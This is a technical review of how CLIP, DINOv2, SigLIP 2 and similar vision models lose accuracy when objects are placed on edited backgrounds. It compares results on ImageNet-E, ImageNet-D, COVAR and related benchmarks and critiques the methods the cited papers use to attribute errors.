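| Model | Original accuracy (%) | Accuracy, colour (%) | Drop (points) | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
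| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 75.56 | 53.02 | 22.54 | 70.2% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 81.56 | 63.08 | 18.48 | 77.3% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 88.61 | 71.42 | 17.19 | 80.6% |
| CLIP RN50x16 | 83.25 | 71.28 | 11.97 | 85.6% |
| EVA-CLIP B/16 | 90.24 | 76.24 | 14.00 | 84.5% |
| EVA-CLIP L/14 | 93.71 | 83.63 | 10.08 | 89.2% |
| EVA-CLIP g/14 | 90.80 | 77.25 | 13.55 | 85.1% |
| EVA-CLIP g/14+ | 93.71 | 83.96 | 9.75 | 89.6% |
| EVA-CLIP E/14+ | 95.84 | 88.33 | 7.51 | 92.2% |
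| DINOv2 ViT-S | 96.78 | 83.85 | 12.93 | 86.6% |
| DINOv2 ViT-B | 97.18 | 89.68 | 7.50 | 92.3% |
| DINOv2 ViT-L | 98.58 | 93.31 | 5.27 | 94.7% |

CLIP shows the same pattern as on ImageNet-E. Smaller patches reduce the drop considerably, a larger transformer reduces it only a little more, and a scaled-up ResNet has a smaller drop than either transformer. Since the two benchmarks use different editors and photographs, this is good evidence that the pattern comes from the models.

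DINOv2 provides the clearest evidence that size helps. Its three models use the same patch size and the same training images, and the drop shrinks from 12.9 points to 5.3 as the network grows. However, Oquab and colleagues trained the smaller networks to imitate a larger one, so the three training runs are not independent.

Malik and colleagues also tested DINOv2 with registers, which are extra tokens, not tied to any part of the image, that the network can use to store general information. Registers reduced the average drop on colour backgrounds from 8.6 to 7.8 points. On adversarial backgrounds, registers raised average accuracy from 68.9% to 73.0%, but accuracy on the original photographs also rose by 1.7 points.

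On caption backgrounds, CLIP's larger transformers lose more accuracy than its smaller ones. The drop is 6.2 points for ViT-B/32, 7.9 for ViT-B/16 and 9.5 for ViT-L/14. This is probably because weaker models gain more from the typical surroundings that the generator adds. With class-label backgrounds, ViT-B/32 gains 5.3 points and ViT-L/14 only 0.8. Relative to the class-label results instead of the originals, the caption drops are 11.5, 10.8 and 10.3 points, so the larger models lose slightly less accuracy.

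When Malik and colleagues applied ImageNet-E's busier edit to their own photographs, CLIP's accuracy fell by 4.12 points on average and EVA-CLIP's by 2.79. Their table lists 39.89% accuracy for CLIP's RN101 after this edit, which would be a drop of 32 points. The correct value is almost certainly 69.89%, because only that value gives the printed average of 73.31%.

### More data or different data?

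EVA-CLIP's B/16 model loses 4.5 fewer points than CLIP's on colour backgrounds. Even these two models, which are about the same size, differ in training data, training recipe and starting weights, so the advantage can't be attributed to any one of these differences.

Comparing the two g/14 models comes closer to isolating the effect of the amount of data. They use the same kind of image encoder, but g/14 was trained on about 400 million image-text pairs and g/14+ on about two billion. The drop is 13.6 points for g/14 and 9.8 for g/14+. The larger text encoder in g/14+ may account for some of the improvement. Size alone doesn't determine the drop, since EVA-CLIP L/14 also loses less than g/14, even though it is much smaller. It was trained on the larger collection.

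The effect of Noisy Student training depends on the size of the network. The method adds about 300 million photographs, labelled by an already trained network. On ImageNet-E's busier backgrounds, it lowers the drop for EfficientNet-B7 from 7.20 to 6.10 points, but for the small EfficientNet-B0 only from 10.71 to 10.51. On random swaps, B0's drop is slightly larger with the extra data. The comparison doesn't include an EfficientNet-L2 trained without Noisy Student, so it is unknown how much the added photographs reduce L2's drop, which is very small.

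Zhang and colleagues compared two ConvNeXt models, one trained only on ImageNet's 1,000 classes and one first trained on ImageNet-22K, which has about 14 million labelled photographs. The model trained on more data did better on all three parts of ImageNet-D, especially the background images, though the paper only plots these results and doesn't give the accuracies. The extra data may have reduced the model's reliance on backgrounds. It may also have made the model's errors less like those of the surrogates, which would raise its score because the benchmark is built from the surrogates' shared failures.

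A network's training task may matter more than the number of images it sees. Li and colleagues compared several versions of ViT-B that were pretrained in different ways and then fine-tuned on ImageNet's labels. MoCo-v3 trains a network to produce matching features for altered views of the same image. SimMIM and MAE train it to fill in hidden patches, and MAE shows it only a quarter of each image.

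| First stage of training | Original accuracy (%) | Drop, busier | Drop, random swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, labels from the start | 95.38 | 8.43 | 10.98 |
| MoCo-v3 | 95.70 | 7.33 | 9.92 |
| SimMIM | 96.14 | 6.76 | 9.33 |
| MAE | 96.12 | 6.21 | 8.18 |
| CLIP | 93.68 | 11.83 | 18.19 |

MAE normally uses only ImageNet's 1.28 million training photographs, without their labels, yet the MAE model loses about half as much accuracy as the one that started with CLIP's 400 million image-caption pairs. This is strong evidence that more pretraining data doesn't always make a model less sensitive to backgrounds. It doesn't show that captions are harmful in general, because the models' second stages of training may also have differed, and Li and colleagues' CLIP model ended up less accurate on the original photographs.

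EVA-CLIP's image encoder was also first trained to reconstruct hidden parts of images. That might be one reason it handles edited backgrounds better than CLIP, but a fair test would compare models given the same caption training, with and without this first stage.

Replacing the training photographs can hurt a model more than adding photographs helps it. Malik and colleagues tested a version of DeiT-S, a small vision transformer, trained on ImageNet pictures repainted in artistic styles. It lost 24.7 points on colour backgrounds, compared with 9.8 for the ordinary version. The style-trained model also started 8 points lower, so some of the drop may come from having less training on ordinary photographs.

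### Fine-tuning helps the larger CLIP model more

The table shows CLIP's drops on ImageNet-E, in percentage points, before and after fine-tuning on ImageNet.

| Edit | B/16, zero-shot | B/16, fine-tuned | L/14-336, zero-shot | L/14-336, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 4.88 | 2.17 | 3.16 | 1.29 |
| Busier | 15.28 | 11.83 | 12.25 | 6.18 |
| Random swap | 20.09 | 18.19 | 16.08 | 8.09 |
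| Adversarial | 36.14 | 38.33 | 29.69 | 19.93 |

For ViT-L/14-336, fine-tuning halves the drop on busier backgrounds and random swaps. For ViT-B/16, it reduces the drop on busier backgrounds by 3.5 points, but it also reduces the drop on the reconstruction control by 2.7 points. Most of the smaller model's gain therefore seems to come from greater tolerance of the editor's artifacts. The difference between the models could be due to size, resolution or the fine-tuning recipe, which the paper describes only for the ViT-B model.

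Training on labelled photographs could reduce the drop by widening the gaps between class scores, as it probably did on the reconstructions, or by teaching the model to use the background less. The results for adversarial backgrounds fit the first explanation better, at least for ViT-B/16, which becomes slightly worse on them even though it starts 13.7 points higher.

The improvement also doesn't extend to every kind of unfamiliar picture. Li and colleagues compared the two versions of ViT-B/16 on several other test sets.

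| Test set | Zero-shot accuracy (%) | Fine-tuned accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 68.3 | 81.2 |
| ImageNet-E, all edits | 62.1 | 77.2 |
| ImageNet-A, photographs selected to be difficult | 50.1 | 35.3 |
| ImageNet-R, paintings and other renditions | 77.6 | 65.0 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 48.3 | 44.9 |

Fine-tuning raises accuracy on ImageNet and on edited versions of its photographs, but lowers it on the last three sets. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that ImageNet-E stays close to ordinary ImageNet. That closeness also makes the benchmark less useful for choosing a model for other pictures. A fine-tuned CLIP might do better than the zero-shot version on photographs with edited backgrounds but worse on photographs from an unfamiliar source. The reversal between supervised models and CLIP on ObjectNet also suggests this.

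### Assistants choosing between two names

On ImageNet-D, vision-language assistants only had to choose between the correct class name and the wrong one that CLIP ViT-L/14 scored highest, so random guessing gives 50% accuracy. The table covers assistants from 2023 and early 2024.

| Assistant | Language model | ImageNet photographs (%) | ImageNet-D, backgrounds (%) | ImageNet-D, all (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
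| LLaVA | Vicuna 13B | 79.32 | 52.89 | 49.65 |
| MiniGPT-4 | Vicuna 13B | 88.77 | 71.81 | 71.96 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Vicuna 13B | 89.08 | 73.31 | 71.95 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | Vicuna 13B | 86.83 | 75.91 | 72.90 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | Hermes-Yi-34B | 85.83 | 68.77 | 64.76 |

A simple correction for guessing makes the drops look larger. Suppose an assistant recognises the object in a share $k$ of the pictures and picks a name at random in the rest. Its accuracy is then

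$$a = k + \frac{1-k}{2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad k = 2a - 1$$

By this measure, LLaVA-1.5 recognises 78% of the ordinary photographs and 47% of the background images. For LLaVA, the figures are 59% and 6%.

The assumption of random guessing is doubtful, though, because the wrong name is meant to be tempting. LLaVA picks the correct name for only 41% of the texture images and 36% of the material images. These scores are too far below 50% to be chance, so something must draw it towards the wrong name. LLaVA may make the same mistakes as CLIP, or it may tend to pick the second name. The correct name comes first in the paper's printed prompt, and the paper doesn't mention shuffling the order, so a tendency to pick the first name would raise a model's score and the opposite tendency would lower it. Asking each question in both orders would remove the problem.

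The wrong name is also harder to reject on ImageNet-D than on ordinary photographs. CLIP ViT-L/14 classifies about three quarters of the ImageNet photographs correctly, so it usually ranks the wrong name second. On ImageNet-D, it always ranks the wrong name first, because the benchmark contains only pictures it misclassified. Part of each assistant's drop may therefore come from a more plausible wrong name. On the filtered ImageNet photographs, LLaVA scored only 41% and MiniGPT-4 65%.

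Zhang and colleagues do not name the assistants' image encoders. In the public releases, LLaVA uses CLIP ViT-L/14, LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-NeXT use the 336-pixel version, and MiniGPT-4 uses an EVA-CLIP encoder. The two CLIP ViT-L/14 encoders, but not the EVA-CLIP one, were among the four surrogate models used to select the images. This should have put the LLaVA models at a disadvantage, but LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4 lose about the same amount on the background images (15.8 and 17.0 points).

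CLIP ViT-L/14 would score 0% on the same two-name question, because it scored the wrong name higher for every picture. LLaVA-1.5 answers correctly for 73% of the background images, although its encoder is closely related and also misclassified all of them. Unless the order of the names explains most of this, the encoder often captures enough information to identify the object. Some of CLIP's errors on ImageNet-D probably arise afterwards, when zero-shot CLIP reduces the picture to one embedding and compares it with class sentences. LLaVA instead passes the features of individual patches to its language model.

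A larger language model didn't help LLaVA-NeXT. The 34-billion-parameter version scores 7 points lower on background images than the 13-billion-parameter one, though their language models also come from different families. Zhang and colleagues write that LLaVA-NeXT does worse than LLaVA-1.5 on ImageNet-D despite better results on other benchmarks, but that holds only for the larger version, since the smaller one does slightly better than LLaVA-1.5.

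### Encoders released since 2024

As of October 2026, SigLIP 2, Perception Encoder, DINOv3 and current multimodal models appear to have no published results on ImageNet-E, ObjectCompose or ImageNet-D. The scores above come from older models and should not serve as estimates for newer ones. COVAR, the 2025 set of edited pictures, has results for 18 CLIP variants, which the next section covers.

Newer encoders have been tested on the photographs in ObjectNet. Siméoni and colleagues trained linear classifiers on frozen features and report that DINOv3 scores 13 points higher than DINOv2. SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder also now outperform the strongest supervised model. These are large improvements, but ObjectNet doesn't isolate the effect of backgrounds.

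*LeVLJEPA* (2026) uses ImageNet-9 to compare three objectives for learning from image-text pairs, keeping the training data and ViT-B/16 design the same. InfoNCE is CLIP's objective. SigLIP's objective classifies each pair separately as a match or a mismatch, and LeVLJEPA's uses no mismatched pairs. The table shows accuracy in per cent and the background gap in points.

| Objective | Original | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | Background gap |
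|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfoNCE | 95.98 | 89.41 | 77.31 | 12.10 |
| SigLIP | 96.44 | 89.41 | 78.35 | 11.06 |
| LeVLJEPA | 96.96 | 91.01 | 79.75 | 11.26 |

The paper concludes that LeVLJEPA is less sensitive to changes in background because it loses the least between the original pictures and Mixed-Rand (17.2 points, compared with 18.1 for SigLIP). But that loss includes the effect of cutting and pasting, and the two models have practically the same background gap. The choice of objective therefore seems to make little difference here. The SigLIP model in this test is not one of the released SigLIP 2 models, which differ in much more than the objective.

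*A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compares encoders attached to the same language model. With 224-pixel images, a SigLIP 2 encoder averages 53.1 across eleven benchmarks and CLIP ViT-L/14 averages 49.8. SigLIP 2's gains are large in captioning and reading text, but the scores are almost identical (89.4 and 89.2) on POPE, which tests whether a model can tell if particular objects are in a picture. POPE is the closest of these benchmarks to a background test, since a model that relies on the setting may report a fork on any dinner table. But POPE uses unedited photographs, so it doesn't test whether the model would still recognise a fork in a forest.

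SigLIP 2 would be a good choice for repeating the older tests. It comes in several sizes, and the So400m model is available at 224, 384 and 512 pixels. Running these versions on ImageNet-E's existing pictures would help separate the effects of model size and input resolution, which increase together in CLIP's larger ResNets.

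## What the models respond to when they fail

A classifier that recognises a plunger on a bathroom floor but not on a badminton court could be failing for any of four reasons, each of which would produce different errors. It may have relied on the bathroom as evidence. The court may lead it to predict a tennis racket. The lines on the court may make the plunger harder to see. Or it may confuse plungers with similar-looking objects on any background.

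| Explanation | When accuracy should be low | Likely wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Lost support from the usual scene | on any unfamiliar background, even a blank one | unrelated to the new scene |
| A misleading new scene | on backgrounds that go with another class | objects that belong in the new scene |
| Poor visibility | on busy or low-contrast backgrounds, and for small or thin objects | no fixed pattern |
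| Similar classes | on original and new backgrounds alike | close relatives of the right class |

Similar classes can't cause an accuracy drop by themselves, because the model would confuse them just as often in the original photographs. But they can make the other three causes more damaging. If a model scores "jaguar" only slightly higher than "cheetah", a small effect from the background is enough to change its answer.

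### Why captions teach scenes

CLIP learns to match photographs with their captions. If a training batch contains several photographs of ducks, the word "duck" isn't enough to match each one with its caption, but "on a pond" might be, so training rewards CLIP for representing the pond. Even if no caption mentions a pond, recognising one helps CLIP match photographs with captions about ducks, as long as duck photographs usually contain ponds.

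Wang and colleagues argue from theory that CLIP's objective "cannot offer additional robustness" to such cues. A short calculation, different from theirs, leads to a similar conclusion under three assumptions. The first is that CLIP has learned perfectly how often pictures and captions occur together in its training data. The second is that the object's appearance and the scene vary independently among pictures with the same caption. The third is that the test pictures break the usual link between object and scene.

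Let $s(x,t)$ be the cosine similarity of picture $x$ and caption $t$, multiplied by CLIP's learned factor. For a picture of object $o$ in scene $b$, CLIP's preference for caption $t_1$ over $t_2$ is then

$$s(x,t_1)-s(x,t_2)=\log\frac{p(o\mid t_1)}{p(o\mid t_2)}+\log\frac{p(b\mid t_1)}{p(b\mid t_2)}$$

The first term is the evidence from the object and the second is the evidence from the scene. Suppose the object's appearance is 20 times as common with plunger captions as with racket captions, but a badminton court is 100 times as common with racket captions. CLIP will then favour the racket by a factor of five. If the background is instead a wall that is equally common with both captions, CLIP will favour the plunger by a factor of 20. Using the scene improves predictions on the training data, and it becomes a mistake only when the test breaks the usual link between object and scene.

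A supervised classifier that had learned its labels perfectly would combine the evidence in the same way, apart from an adjustment for how common each class is, so caption training is neither an advantage nor a disadvantage in this calculation. Real data also violate the assumption that object and scene vary independently, because an animal's pose often depends on where it is, as with CounterAnimal's flamingos. Captions that name the object and the scene separately might even teach CLIP to tell them apart. Wang and colleagues also found that larger models and better training data reduce the problem, so the training objective isn't the only factor.

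### Finding the regions that support an answer

Agarwal and colleagues developed a method called Concept Cluster Importance (CCI) to find out which parts of a picture CLIP's answer depends on. It works in four steps:

1. Sort the picture's patches into clusters with similar embeddings. One cluster might cover most of a bird and another the water around it.
2. Hide one cluster by setting the attention to its patches to zero in every layer. Attention controls how much information each token takes from the others, so the final embedding no longer contains anything from those patches.
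3. Measure how far the picture's similarity to a class sentence falls, from $s$ to $s_k$ for cluster $k$.
4. Repeat this for every cluster and turn the falls into weights, which form a map of the picture:

$$w_k = \frac{s-s_k}{\sum_j (s-s_j)}$$

Blocking attention avoids painting black patches over the picture, which could themselves cause errors. To check the maps, the researchers replaced the highest-ranked pixels with noise, about 0.5% of the picture at a time, and recorded CLIP's accuracy at each step. The area under the accuracy curve was 0.181 for CCI and 0.246 for the next best method. The smaller area means accuracy fell sooner, so CCI is better at finding the regions CLIP's accuracy depends on.

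CCI can still miss evidence that two regions both provide. If a bird and the water around it are each enough for the right answer, hiding only one may barely change the similarity.

To classify an error, Agarwal and colleagues make a map for the class that CLIP wrongly chose. They use intersection over union to compare it with foreground and background masks from GroundedSAM, a segmentation tool. If the map matches the background mask better, they call the error background-driven. Otherwise, they call it foreground-driven and use GPT-4o to judge from the two class names whether the classes look alike.

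This procedure can miss background effects for two reasons. First, Agarwal and colleagues prompted GroundedSAM to mark "foreground objects" as well as the named class, so that a distracting bucket, for example, would count as foreground. Under the definition used here, a bucket next to the labelled animal is background. Second, the overlap measure can favour small regions. Suppose a bird fills 10% of the frame, and the map highlights half of the bird plus a patch of water covering 9% of the frame. The overlap score is 26% for the bird and 9% for the background, so the error counts as foreground-driven even though most of the highlighted area is water.

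### COVAR: 33 classes in 20 places

The COVAR benchmark covers 33 classes, including zebras, stoves and submarines. Agarwal and colleagues used an image-editing model called Emu2 to put every object into 20 settings, such as a railway track, a living room and a snowy landscape, producing 33,000 pictures. They told Emu2 in words to leave the object intact, but they describe neither a mask to enforce this nor a reconstruction control, so damage to the objects could account for some of the drop.

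CLIP ViT-B/16 lost 23.78 points on average, but the loss varied widely between classes. It was close to zero for chimpanzees, sea anemones and warplanes, and more than 50 points each for alligator lizards, slugs and water ouzels (small birds that live by streams).

The result for sea anemones is hard to reconcile with lost support, because they nearly always appear underwater. Their unusual shape may be enough for CLIP to recognise them anywhere, or Emu2 may have left some water around them. Slugs and water ouzels have typical habitats too, but they are also small and plain and resemble other ImageNet classes, so their large losses fit all of the explanations.

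Barn spiders provide better evidence about visibility. CLIP ViT-B/16 lost about 20% on them, while ViT-B/32, which uses larger patches, lost about 80%. Both models were tested on the same edited pictures, so the railway tracks and beaches alone can't explain the difference. A spider's thin legs take up little of a large patch, which may make the spider harder to separate from its surroundings. The black widow's 47-point loss on ImageNet-E fits this explanation.

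### What the percentages are shares of

Agarwal and colleagues also used CCI to analyse CounterAnimal, which has photographs of each species on an easy and a hard background. CLIP ViT-B/16 misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones. The figures for background-driven errors were 6.23% and 7.26%, which the researchers call "nearly identical". They conclude that most failures come from confusing similar classes, and that accuracy is a poor measure of how much a model relies on the background.

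The paper doesn't define these percentages, but they must be shares of the errors, because the figure for similar-class errors across all of CounterAnimal is 60.4%. That is higher than CLIP's error rate in either group of photographs.

Background-driven errors therefore affect about 2.0% of the easy photographs and 3.4% of the hard ones, a rate about 70% higher. The two groups are less alike than they appear from the original percentages, but this difference accounts for only 1.4 of the 14.5 points between their error rates.

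Backgrounds account for 7% of CLIP's errors on CounterAnimal, and about a third of the errors are neither background-driven nor confusions between similar classes. In some of these remaining cases, CLIP responded to a different foreground object. If it did so in all of them, backgrounds and other objects together would account for about 40% of the errors.

### Attention on the object doesn't rule out the background

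CCI measures support for the class that the model chose, but a classification depends on the difference in support between two classes. The invented similarities below, for a picture of a jaguar in grass, show how CCI can therefore hide the effect of the background.

| What CLIP can use | "Cheetah" | "Jaguar" | Lead of "cheetah" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 0.290 | 0.285 | +0.005 |
| Grass hidden | 0.275 | 0.280 | −0.005 |
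| Animal hidden | 0.200 | 0.190 | +0.010 |

Hiding the animal lowers the similarity to "cheetah" by 0.090, and hiding the grass lowers it by 0.015. CCI would therefore give the animal 86% of the weight and count the mistake as foreground-driven, even though CLIP would have answered correctly without the grass. Measuring how much hiding each cluster changes the wrong class's lead over the right one would show the grass's effect, and would require only one more class sentence.

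COVAR's results allow a partial check, because it includes the same photographs before and after editing. The table shows each type of CLIP ViT-B/16 error as a percentage of all pictures. The "original" column is an estimate, which assumes that the error shares for ImageNet as a whole (9.1% background-driven and 46.6% similar-class) also hold for COVAR's 33 classes.

| Type of error | Original, estimated (%) | New backgrounds (%) | Increase (points) |
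|---|---|---|---|
| Background-driven | 2.2 | 7.5 | 5.3 |
| Similar class | 11.2 | 20.9 | 9.7 |
| Other foreground-driven | 10.6 | 19.5 | 8.8 |
| All errors | 24.0 | 47.8 | 23.8 |

More than three quarters of the additional errors count as foreground-driven, although the edit was meant to change only the background. Similar-class errors nearly double, and they would still increase by about 6 points even if the original photographs had CounterAnimal's higher share of them.

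This increase means that CLIP confuses similar classes more often on some backgrounds than on others. The new scenes may have changed the prediction when two classes scored almost equally, or made the animals' markings harder to see, or Emu2 may have altered the objects. CCI can't separate these causes. The small share of background-driven errors in CounterAnimal is therefore weak evidence that backgrounds matter little there, though differences in the animals' poses could still explain much of the gap.

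Li and colleagues found a related problem in heat maps of ImageNet-E pictures that networks had classified correctly before editing. An ordinary ResNet-50 switched from "night snake" to "spider web" when the background became complex, and its heat map shifted towards the background. A style-trained network classified a sea urchin as an acorn even though its heat map stayed on the animal. These are selected examples, but the sea urchin shows that a network can focus on the right region and still misclassify the object.

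### Eighteen CLIP-type models on COVAR

Agarwal and colleagues tested 18 CLIP-type models, including four versions of SigLIP 2. The table gives results for seven of them on COVAR's new backgrounds, with errors converted to percentages of all pictures. LAION-2B and DFN-5B are collections of image-text pairs.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Background-driven (%) | Similar class (%) | Other errors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
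| OpenAI ViT-B/32 | 47.9 | 7.3 | 19.4 | 25.4 |
| OpenAI ViT-B/16 | 52.2 | 7.5 | 20.9 | 19.5 |
| OpenAI ViT-L/14 | 56.5 | 7.4 | 19.3 | 16.8 |
| LAION-2B ViT-bigG/14 | 61.6 | 6.8 | 19.7 | 11.9 |
| SigLIP 2 B/32, 256 pixels | 54.8 | 16.3 | 15.2 | 13.7 |
| SigLIP 2 B/16, 512 pixels | 64.9 | 7.1 | 18.2 | 9.8 |
| DFN-5B ViT-H/14, 378 pixels | 65.2 | 5.5 | 18.9 | 10.3 |

The last model is 17.3 points more accurate than the first, and 15 of those points come from the "other" column, which counts mistakes that are neither background-driven nor between similar classes. Better models make far fewer of these mistakes. CCI explains them least well, because they could come from a distracting object, a damaged object or a vague outline. The comparison leaves out accuracy on the original photographs, so it doesn't show how much accuracy each model lost.

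Smaller patches are associated with fewer background-driven errors in SigLIP 2 but not in OpenAI's models, although the researchers conclude that smaller patches consistently reduce reliance on backgrounds. SigLIP 2's B/32 model, which has larger patches, makes more than twice as many of these errors as its B/16 model, though the B/16 model also uses larger images. Among OpenAI's models, ViT-B/32 has a slightly smaller share of background-driven errors than ViT-B/16 in seven of COVAR's eight sets of pictures, which include rotated, cropped and otherwise altered versions.

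They also credit carefully selected training data with reducing background reliance, but the evidence is weak. Four ViT-L/14 models with the same input size but different training data have almost the same share of background-driven errors, from 15.7% to 17.1%.

Shrinking the object has a much larger effect. The researchers did this by placing each picture on a larger canvas and letting Stable Diffusion fill in the extra space. Accuracy for OpenAI's ViT-B/16 fell from 52.2% to 25.0%, and the share of its errors driven by the background rose from 15.6% to 33.9%. Changing the viewpoint lowered accuracy almost as much, to 26.1%, but raised that share only to 16.8%. Small objects seem to make CLIP depend more on the scene, which would make sense because a smaller object provides less evidence.

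Part of the increase may come from the measurement. ViT-B/16 has 196 patches, and the CCI examples use seven clusters, so a cluster contains 28 patches on average. A very small object might fill only a few patches and share a cluster with its surroundings. CCI would then assign the object's influence to the background.

### When the usual scene disappears

A background that hides the usual scene without suggesting another class would best test whether models fail because they lose the helpful context of that scene. ImageNet-E's plainer backgrounds come close to this, and lost context could explain part of the accuracy drop they caused.

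*Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) tests the idea differently, by adding random noise only to a region that photographs of a class share but that isn't part of the object. For loggerhead turtles, this region is in the background. The table shows accuracy in per cent before and after adding the noise.

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 96.9 | 23.1 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 84.6 | 30.8 |
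| EfficientNet-B7 | 89.2 | 53.8 |
| ViT-B/32, supervised | 76.9 | 46.2 |

All four models do much worse even though the noise targets the turtle's surroundings. ResNet-50 starts with the highest accuracy and ends with the lowest, so a model can do well on ordinary photographs and still depend heavily on the scene. But the example illustrates a feature already known to be misleading, and the percentages are consistent with a test set of only about 65 pictures. The noise could also interfere with the models in ways unrelated to losing the sea. Adding equally strong noise to a background region that carries no information about the class would measure that effect.

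### When the new scene suggests another answer

If a background misleads a model, the model's wrong answers should be things that fit that background. Agarwal and colleagues list the classes that CLIP predicted most often for each of several COVAR backgrounds. On railway tracks, the top classes were locomotive, bullet train and freight car. In two of their example pictures, CLIP labelled a small elephant on a railway track as a freight car and a barn spider on a beach as a crab.

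The railway result is good evidence that the background misled CLIP. COVAR contains no bullet trains or freight cars, so those answers must be wrong. The other backgrounds are harder to interpret. Camel is the top answer in the desert and bullfrog in the swamp, but both animals are among the 33 classes. CLIP may have recognised real camels more easily in a desert, in which case the scene helped it.

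The existing pictures would allow a better test. For a class $c$ and a background $b$ that goes with it, one could calculate

$$\frac{P(\hat y = c \mid b,\; y \neq c)}{P(\hat y = c \mid \text{other backgrounds},\; y \neq c)}$$

where $y$ is the true class and $\hat y$ the model's answer. Leaving out the real camels means that only false answers of "camel" count. A ratio well above 1 for deserts would show that the desert itself suggests camels.

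Tasks with only two possible answers can also show when a scene misleads a model. *Spurious Feature Eraser* (2024) tested CLIP on telling spiders from crabs and found that it recognised only about 42% of spiders on beaches. Guessing would get 50% right, so the absence of the spider's usual scene doesn't fully explain the result. Something biases CLIP towards "crab", and the beach is the obvious candidate, but CLIP might favour "crab" on any background. Testing it on pictures of spiders in a neutral setting would show whether it does. A misleading background doesn't always determine CLIP's answer, since it still recognised most waterbirds on land in *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models*.

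Generated scenes could mislead CLIP with written words as well as objects. *From What to How* identified more than 220 failure cases and grouped them into four types: class names with several meanings, compound names such as "Egyptian cat", text in the image, and misleading visual cues. COVAR's marketplaces and city streets might well contain signs, and an error caused by a sign would be weak evidence of how CLIP responds to the place itself.

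To look for misleading scenes, Zhang and colleagues used CLIP to find the ImageNet photographs most similar to individual ImageNet-D pictures. The matches either had a similar background or showed an object that goes with that background. This fits their example of a bench in a swimming pool, which CLIP ViT-L/14 labelled "swimming trunks".

These matches show that CLIP's embedding contains information about the scene, as we would expect from an embedding trained to match whole captions. A picture of a bench in a pool resembles other pictures of pools. ImageNet-D also contains only pictures that CLIP models had misclassified, so matches with the wrong object were already likely. The paper gives examples but doesn't count how often each kind of match occurs. A fairer test would search with an unfiltered set of pictures and count how often the closest match shares the object, the scene or neither.

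### Leopard spots, checks and stripes

On ImageNet-E, leopard-spot backgrounds lowered an ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy by 35.52 points, compared with 13.34 for randomly swapped backgrounds, possibly because the spots acted as evidence for the class "leopard". But checks lowered accuracy by 27.56 points and stripes by 29.79, so any bold pattern would probably cause most of the loss seen with spots.

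The next table compares the drop on leopard spots with the average drop on checks, stripes and the eight trigrams. All the networks are ResNet-50s.

| Training | Leopard spots (drop) | Other patterns (average drop) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 35.5 | 28.6 | +6.9 |
| Style (SIN) | 28.8 | 40.7 | −11.9 |
| Debiased | 24.8 | 29.0 | −4.3 |
| Adversarial | 56.9 | 43.1 | +13.8 |

The ordinary network loses more accuracy on leopard spots than on the other patterns, while the style-trained and debiased ones lose less. Their training discourages them from relying on texture alone, so this is what we would expect if spots led the ordinary network to predict "leopard". The adversarially trained network's results show that other factors matter too. Counting how many of the wrong answers were "leopard" would be a more direct test, but Li and colleagues don't report that number.

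Against the trigram pattern, the style-trained network labelled a goldfish "dishwasher". The paper suggests it may have mistaken the pattern for dishes. The debiased network labelled a sea slug on the same pattern "shopping basket". These mistakes suggest that even an abstract pattern can resemble an object to a network, so it can be hard to tell whether a network failed because the animal was hard to see or because the background misled it.

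### Changing the training or the model

Li and colleagues' training with swapped backgrounds, described earlier, improved accuracy about as much on ordinary photographs as on edited ones. Their results on other test sets also weaken the case that the training specifically reduces reliance on backgrounds. The table shows the ResNet-50's accuracy before and after the additional training.

| Test set | Before (%) | After (%) | Gain (points) |
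|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 77.5 | 79.0 | 1.5 |
| ImageNet-E, average | 83.7 | 85.0 | 1.3 |
| ImageNet-V2, newly collected photographs | 65.7 | 67.2 | 1.5 |
| ImageNet-A, difficult photographs | 6.5 | 9.4 | 2.9 |
| ImageNet-R, artistic renditions | 39.6 | 40.7 | 1.1 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 27.5 | 29.4 | 1.9 |

Sketches usually have little or no background, yet the gain on them is larger than on ImageNet-E. The background swaps may therefore have helped mainly by adding variety to the training images, which often improves a network in general. However, the ImageNet-E average also includes changes of size, position and rotation, so the gain on new backgrounds alone could be larger than the average. Training a second network on objects swapped only onto backgrounds from their own class would help show whether variety explains the gain, because its training images would be equally varied but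 their backgrounds would still predict the class.

*From Weights to Concepts* (2026) changes CLIP ViT-L/14 without retraining it. The method splits the weights in the model's last four layers into 4,096 directions and describes each with up to five concepts. GPT-5-mini scores how closely each direction's concepts relate to backgrounds or locations, from 1 to 5. The method then switches off every direction that scores at least 3, aiming to make CLIP more robust on Waterbirds.

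Switching off the directions in CLIP that respond to backgrounds tests the cause of an error more directly than a heat map does, because it removes information and checks whether the answer changes. If CLIP had relied too much on scenes, accuracy should rise for birds on the wrong background and fall only slightly for birds on the right one. However, a direction that responds to water might also carry information about webbed feet or wet feathers, so switching it off could make the birds themselves harder to recognise. Switching off the same number of directions unrelated to backgrounds would provide a control.
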